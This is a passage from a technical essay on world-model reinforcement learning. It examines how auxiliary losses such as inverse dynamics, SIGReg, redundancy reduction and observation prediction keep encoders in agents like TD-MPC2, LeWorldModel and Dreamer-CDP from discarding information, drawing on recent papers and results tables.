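The TD-MPC2 paper covers more tasks. Hansen and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned it separately on each of ten new tasks. After 20,000 steps on the new task, its average score was about twice that of an agent trained from scratch. This is a useful head start, since 20,000 steps are only 20 episodes in one of the two groups of tasks and 100 in the other.

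This experiment is a weaker test of lost distinctions than the walking experiment, though, because the whole network, including the encoder, kept learning, and every new task supplied its own reward. If the encoder had merged two situations that the agent needed to tell apart in the new task, the new reward and value losses could separate them again. Earlier learning about movement or object handling could double the score even if some distinctions were missing at first. Hansen and colleagues call the results exploratory and regard adapting world models to new tasks as an open problem.

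Neither experiment used a latent goal, so neither tested whether distances in latent space indicate progress. A stricter test would be to train an agent with a reward based on the cup's position, freeze its encoder, and then set goals that differ only in the cup's rotation.

### Several rewards for one encoder

Training on several rewards can make an encoder useful for more goals. Suppose all tasks share one encoder and one dynamics model, which receive no information about the current task, and each task has its own reward network. With zero loss, the encoder can merge two situations only if they are bisimilar under every reward. If any one reward differs between them, now or later, their latent states must differ too.

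In the switch room, a reward for being at position 4 requires five latent states, one for each position, and a reward for having the switch on requires only two. Together they require all 5 × 2 = 10. The agent could then recognise a picture of position 2 with the switch on, although neither reward singles out that situation.

What the rewards depend on matters more than how many there are. Adding a reward for each of the five positions adds nothing to the reward for position 4 alone, because none of them depends on the switch. Rewards also add distinctions only in the environment where they apply. Hansen and colleagues trained their largest TD-MPC2 model on 80 tasks, but these involved many different bodies and objects. A reward for making a simulated dog run does not require the encoder to represent which way a cup faces.

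A designer could also turn goals into rewards. Hansen and colleagues suggest using any measure of task completion as the reward, including the distance, in an existing learned representation, between the current observation and a goal. Such a reward could preserve any distinction that the existing representation makes. But if the distance came from the encoder being trained, an encoder with constant output would make every distance 0, and the resulting constant reward could not prevent the collapse. Hansen and colleagues describe using such rewards for large-scale training as an open problem.

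### When the encoder knows the task

In TD-MPC2's multitask models, every network, including the encoder, receives a learned vector e that identifies the task, so the latent state is E(o, e). These models therefore do not meet the condition that the encoder receives no information about the task. The original TD-MPC also added a task label to the observation in its multitask experiments.

When the encoder receives a task label, it can drop different information for each task. In the switch room, it can encode only the position when the label indicates the position task, and only the switch setting when the label indicates the switch task. All losses can still be zero, because each task gets the information it needs. An encoder trained on both rewards may therefore never represent both properties at once.

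Now the agent receives a picture of position 4 with the switch on. It ignores the switch when it encodes the picture under the position label, and the position when it uses the switch label. TD-MPC2's planner uses a single label. A planner could recover the full goal by encoding the picture under both labels, predicting with both and adding the two distances, but it would need to know in advance which labels cover the relevant properties.

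The encoder could learn a separate encoding for each task, but all tasks share the same weights, and one encoding that works for several tasks may be easier to learn. Hansen and colleagues found that the learned task labels reflected the body and objects involved more than the aim of the task. For instance, opening a door and closing it had similar labels. If two labels are almost identical, a smooth encoder will produce similar latent states for both, so it has to preserve what each task needs. The encoder is therefore less likely to drop information that one task doesn't need but a closely related task does. This evidence is indirect, because Hansen and colleagues examined the labels and not the latent states.

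The label chosen for a new task can also affect which distinctions the encoder makes at first, even with the same weights and observation. Hansen and colleagues allow either the label of a similar known task or a random vector.

### Later multitask agents

Newt (Hansen and others, 2026) uses a shared world model and planning for hundreds of tasks. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with MR.Q, which trains its encoder to predict rewards, latents and termination but does not plan. Both agents learned from many tasks at once and received a language description of the current task. Over 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks, and it remained ahead in longer tests of up to 50 million steps.

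Obando-Ceron and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the benefit of world models comes from the representations they learn, not from planning. When they removed the predictive losses from MR.Q, its performance fell considerably. But good representations cannot be the whole reason for MR.Q's lead over Newt, because TD3, an agent with no separate encoder, matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks in another of their comparisons. MR.Q beat TD3 in only three of those groups. TD3's policy and value networks received the raw measurements and the encoded task description directly, so no encoder could discard measurements before they reached those networks.

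Obando-Ceron and colleagues report that MR.Q transferred better than Newt to unseen tasks, both before further training and after a small amount of it. The result before further training is a closer test of pursuing a changed goal than the earlier finetuning experiments, because the agent has not yet received any reward for the new task. However, the agent still receives the goal as a task description, which its networks learned to use through rewards on other tasks. It may succeed because the new task resembles an old one, and it never has to measure its distance to a latent goal.

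## Other training signals that keep latent states informative

A loss that does not depend on the reward can preserve information needed only for a later goal, and it can keep latent states distinct before the agent has found any reward. Researchers have tried several such losses, either in place of reward prediction or alongside it. The losses differ in how strongly they penalize a constant encoder and in which situations the encoder may still map to the same latent state.

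### Predicting the action

An inverse dynamics model h takes two successive latent states and predicts the action that the agent took between them. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder on this prediction together with latent consistency, without any reward, target network or stop-gradient. For a recorded step from o to o′ with action a, their loss is

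‖d(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λ ‖h(E(o), E(o′)) − a‖².

A constant encoder gives h the same input at every step, so its best prediction is always the average action. The second term then equals λ times the variance of the actions, which is 1/3 for a motor torque spread evenly between −1 and 1. This penalty doesn't depend on how rare the reward is, but it shrinks if the recorded actions barely vary.

Suppose the recordings from the switch room include all three actions in every situation. At positions 1 to 3, a move right raises the position by one, a move left lowers it by one, and a toggle leaves it unchanged. The change in position is enough to identify the action, so the encoder doesn't need to represent the switch. At position 0, a blocked move left and a toggle both leave the position unchanged, so the encoder must represent the switch to distinguish them. The same is true at position 4, where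 moves to the right are blocked.

Consistency extends the distinction to the rest of the room. Moving left from position 1 leads to position 0 and does not affect the switch. The dynamics model cannot predict two different latent states at position 0 from a single one at position 1, so the two switch settings must have different latent states at position 1 as well and, by the same reasoning, at positions 2 and 3.

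The two losses together separate all ten situations. If two situations shared a latent state and the agent kept moving left from both, consistency would require the situations it reached to share one too. This would eventually merge either the two switch settings at position 0, which the inverse model rules out, or positions 0 and 1 with the same setting. In the second case, a blocked move left and a move right from position 0 would produce the same pair of latent states, and h could not tell them apart. The two losses therefore require ten latent states without any reward, compared with the five required by a reward that depends only on position.

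Ivashkov and colleagues used small artificial worlds to test what information such an encoder keeps. In one, each action moved a dot across a white image. Without the inverse loss, the encoder mapped every position of the dot to the same latent state. With the loss, the 64 latent numbers varied in essentially two directions, which matched the dot's two coordinates. When the researchers added a second dot that moved at random, the encoder ignored it.

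Another world contained a triangle that moved and turned. The researchers froze the trained encoder and trained a decoder to show what the latent states contained. When the actions controlled only the triangle's position and the triangle turned at random, the decoder drew a round blur in the right place. When the actions also controlled its rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. Inverse dynamics can therefore preserve a cup's rotation when a robot arm must turn the cup's printed side towards the camera, provided the arm's actions visibly turn the cup.

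The pressure to encode an object is weaker when actions affect it only through contact. In Push-T, a linear map from the latent states explained 66% of the variance in the T-shaped block's orientation, compared with 93% for a model trained with LeWorldModel's regulariser. A small neural network explained 88% and 99%, respectively. This is probably because the inverse model can usually infer the action from the pusher's own movement, without information about the block.

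Planning towards a goal picture worked about equally well with both methods on three tasks. On the fourth, moving a cube, inverse dynamics succeeded 84% of the time and LeWorldModel's regulariser 59%. The setup somewhat favours inverse dynamics, because Ivashkov and colleagues chose λ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 30, but gave the regulariser the same weight throughout. Their models also predicted from a single frame, while the original LeWorldModel used three on the cube task and did better.

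*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which inverse dynamics had a smaller lead on the cube task, 83.7% against 69.7%, and did worse on Reacher, 73.2% against 82.3%. Performance also depends heavily on λ. A value of 0.1 was best for moving between two rooms but reduced planning on Reacher to nearly random performance.

Inverse dynamics cannot distinguish actions that have the same visible effect. It also does not directly train the encoder to keep information about things that actions do not influence, such as a moving obstacle. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that a later task may need this information but consider the bias towards controllable things a strength.

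### Forcing latent states to spread out

LeWorldModel, whose planning success fell on all four test tasks without its regulariser, prevents collapse by controlling the distribution of its latent states. The regulariser, SIGReg, works on a batch of latent states at a time:

1. It draws 1,024 random directions in latent space.
2. It projects every latent state onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
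3. It penalises each list for differing from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

According to *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026), SIGReg takes a direction u and a number τ, averages exp(iτ u·z) over the latent states z in the batch, and compares the average with exp(−τ²/2), its value for a standard normal distribution. That value is 0.61 at τ = 1 and 0.14 at τ = 2. If every latent state is the same vector, the average has magnitude 1 for every τ. Unlike SimNorm, SIGReg therefore penalises a constant encoder whichever vector it outputs.

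However, SIGReg's penalty depends only on how the latent states are distributed, so it would not change if two observations in a batch swapped latent states. An encoder could also give the same latent state to images that differ only in the setting of a switch and still produce a bell curve, as long as other things in the images varied enough. SIGReg forces latent states to spread out, but the prediction loss has to determine what the differences between them represent.

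In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found a case in which this went wrong. They trained LeWorldModel on a game with a white ball that bounces around by itself and a red ball that moves only when the agent acts. The agent must bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so it needs to know where both are.

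The researchers measured how well the distance between two latent states matched the distance between a ball's positions in the two corresponding observations. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, which the agent controls. The latent states were widely spread, so they had not collapsed, but the distances between them did not reflect the red ball's position. Planning four steps ahead succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

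Zhu and colleagues then trained a small additional network to predict information about the balls' positions from the latent state, with the simulator supplying the true positions. Success rose to 92.4%. The red ball's correlation rose to 0.43, while the white ball's fell from 0.42 to 0.33. On four standard tasks, where LeWorldModel already planned fairly well, the same addition raised success by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

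Despite the near-zero correlation, the red ball's position might still be readable from the latent states but barely affect distances, as in the models that Hu, Dubost and Zhong studied. In the same paper, LeWorldModel's correlations on Reacher and the cube task were also close to zero (0.01 and 0.02), yet it succeeded in 85% and 66% of trials. Training a separate network to read the red ball's position from the frozen latent states would help show whether the encoder kept or lost it.

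Inverse dynamics should preserve information about the red ball, because its movement reveals the action. But it would not require the encoder to keep information about the white ball, which the agent has to avoid. Training with SIGReg and inverse dynamics together might preserve both, but neither paper tested this on the game.

Zeng and colleagues found a related fault in LeWorldModel on the cube task. In one failed trial, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal, although another candidate plan would have brought it within 1.5 cm. When the researchers ran both plans in the simulator and encoded the actual outcomes, the failed plan's outcome was still closer to the goal in latent space, so better predictions would not have corrected the choice. Across a larger set of comparisons, latent distances ranked physical differences in the wrong order 45.5% of the time. Their method, which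 adds five losses and uses true robot and object positions during training, reduced this to 32.8% and raised planning success from 69.7% to 81.7%.

Despite these failures, SIGReg can preserve physical information. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the block's angle from LeWorldModel's latent states, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true angle. But they found that LeWorldModel planned less well than its competitors in the simple two-room task. They suggest that a scene with so little variety makes it hard for the encoder to produce latent states that follow a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

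### Matching image features

R2-Dreamer keeps the architecture of Dreamer, including a latent state that combines the current image with a memory of earlier steps, but it has no decoder. It compares the latent state with features of the image instead of with pixels. An image encoder turns the current frame into a vector of features e, and a linear map turns the latent state into a vector k of the same length. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, over a batch, between feature i of k and feature j of e. The loss is

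Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ², with α = 0.0005.

The first sum is lowest when each feature of k rises and falls with the matching feature of e. The second penalises correlations between non-matching features, which discourages several features from carrying the same information. This is why the method is called redundancy reduction.

If the image encoder's output e is constant, all correlations are 0 in R2-Dreamer's code, so each feature adds 1 to the loss. But the loss would not help the encoder recover, because the code blocks the gradient through e, and no change to k can raise a correlation above 0 while e is constant. The loss also does not determine what the features of e represent. If none of them responds to an object, the latent state can leave out that object too.

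*R2-Dreamer* tests the method on five control tasks in which the important objects are very small. In one, the ball the agent must catch in a cup is a twelfth of its normal size, and in another, the pole it must balance is a twentieth of its normal width. R2-Dreamer scored well above agents with a decoder and agents that randomly shift their training images. The loss may help because it rescales every feature to the same variance, so a feature that tracks a tiny ball counts as much as one that tracks the background.

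R2-Dreamer probably also benefits from not shifting its training images. Adding random shifts significantly lowered its scores on these five tasks, although it slightly raised them on 20 standard tasks. TD-MPC2 does shift its training images, so its lower scores do not show that its reward, value and consistency losses are bad at preserving small objects.

R2-Dreamer also learned to predict reward, value and whether the episode continues, so the experiments do not show what information redundancy reduction would preserve on its own. Those predictions alone were not enough for this architecture, because a version of Dreamer with neither a decoder nor a replacement for it did worse on the standard tasks.

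### Predicting a continuous encoding

*Dreamer-CDP* replaces Dreamer's decoder with a simpler loss. The image encoder turns each frame into a vector of continuous numbers u, and the model predicts this vector from its memory of earlier steps. If û is the prediction, the loss is

−cos(sg(u), û),

which reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A constant encoder costs nothing here, because û can always equal u. Like latent consistency, this loss does not by itself force any two situations apart.

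The agent also protects against collapse by predicting reward and whether the episode continues, using a stop-gradient, and training its predictors at a higher learning rate than its encoder. The table shows Crafter scores, which give extra weight to rare achievements.

| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer, with a decoder | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP without gradients from reward prediction | 12.7% |
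| Dreamer-CDP without Dreamer's own latent prediction losses | 6.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without continuous latent prediction | 3.2% |
| MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values | 7.3% |

Dreamer-CDP still scored 12.7% when reward prediction did not train the encoder, so its latent states had probably not collapsed. In the simulated cheetah experiment, latent states did collapse once the reward gradient no longer reached the encoder. Latent prediction therefore seems to need reward to prevent collapse only for some agents and tasks. Dreamer-CDP also predicts whether the episode continues, which may have helped prevent collapse without the reward signal.

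Dreamer-CDP's lead over Dreamer is small compared with the variation between runs, and Dreamer collected more total reward (11.7 against 9.8). Still, Dreamer-CDP comes close to matching an agent with a decoder on Crafter, where earlier decoder-free agents had fallen well behind. MuDreamer's low score suggests a limit to action prediction. *Dreamer-CDP* attributes that score to the comparatively weak action signal in Crafter.

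### Bringing observations back

An agent can predict future observations as well as future latent states. Like reconstruction, this loss encourages latent states to retain information about the whole observation, since a constant encoder would leave a prediction error equal to the full variance of the pixels. It works before the agent has found any reward, and it could preserve details needed for a goal that nobody had planned, such as the print on the side of a cup.

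It also shares the drawback of reconstruction that large areas of the image can outweigh small objects. For example, an object of four pixels might be equally likely to be in either of two places in an 84-by-84 greyscale image. If the encoder drops the object's position, the decoder predicts half brightness in both places, so eight pixels are each off by 0.5 and the squared error is 8 × 0.25 = 2. If half of the image is also brighter by 0.1 in half of the frames, ignoring this change puts 3,528 pixels off by 0.05 each, for a squared error of 8.8. Tracking the lighting therefore reduces the error by more than four times as much as tracking the object.

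In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested observation prediction as an additional training signal. Their agent, OG-SPR, does not plan. It trains its encoder on four losses: value, the total reward over the next few steps, latent states up to five steps ahead, and the next image. After 500,000 steps on each of 28 control tasks with camera input, it averaged 626 points out of 1,000, compared with 599 for MR.Q and 485 for TD-MPC2.

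The researchers then removed parts of the agent. The last column compares each score with that of DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ.

| Version of OG-SPR | Average score | Average relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 626 | 5.05 |
| No observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| No latent prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
| No short-term reward prediction | 613 | 4.60 |
| No adapters | 597 | 3.73 |

Removing observation prediction lowered the average score by 11 points, less than removing latent prediction did. The benefit of observation prediction looks larger in the relative scores because a few hard tasks strongly affect them. For example, on a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk, DrQ-v2 scored 2 points and OG-SPR scored 15, which is a large ratio even though 15 points still means very poor walking. When Liu and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the relative scores, the version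 without observation prediction did marginally better than the complete agent (1.63 against 1.61).

The adapters are small linear layers that keep latent prediction from acting directly on the representation that all the losses share. Removing them hurt the agent more than removing any one of the three auxiliary losses. Liu and colleagues suspect that latent prediction constrains the shared representation too much. Adding a useful loss can therefore hurt an agent if it conflicts with the other losses over the shared representation.

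The two kinds of prediction also preserved somewhat different information. Liu and colleagues froze the trained networks and used linear maps to recover the robot's physical state. The version without observation prediction tended to represent the current state more accurately, while the version without latent prediction generally represented the next state better.

These results only modestly support restoring observation prediction for an agent with frequent rewards and a fixed task. OG-SPR took 18% longer to train than MR.Q, and its average score on Atari was lower. In TD-MPC, replacing latent consistency with reconstruction gave less consistent results, which suggests that observation prediction works better as an addition than as a substitute. Observation prediction should help more when rewards are rare or goals may change, but Liu and colleagues measured only how much of the training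 reward agents collected.

The table compares these signals, along with the direct supervision of object positions that Zhu and colleagues used.

| Signal | What it forces | What it can miss | Does it need reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Differences that reveal the action and, with consistency, differences that lead to them | Things that actions do not influence; actions with the same visible effect | No |
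| SIGReg | Spread in every direction | Any particular object or property | No |
| Redundancy reduction | Whatever the image features respond to | Objects that the image features ignore | No, but R2-Dreamer also predicted reward and value |
| Continuous latent prediction | Nothing by itself | Potentially everything | No, but Dreamer-CDP did better with reward prediction |
| Next-observation prediction | Visible differences in the next image | Small objects; anything outside the image | No, but OG-SPR also trained on reward and value |
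| Object positions | The positions of labelled objects | Everything without a label | No, but it needs position labels |
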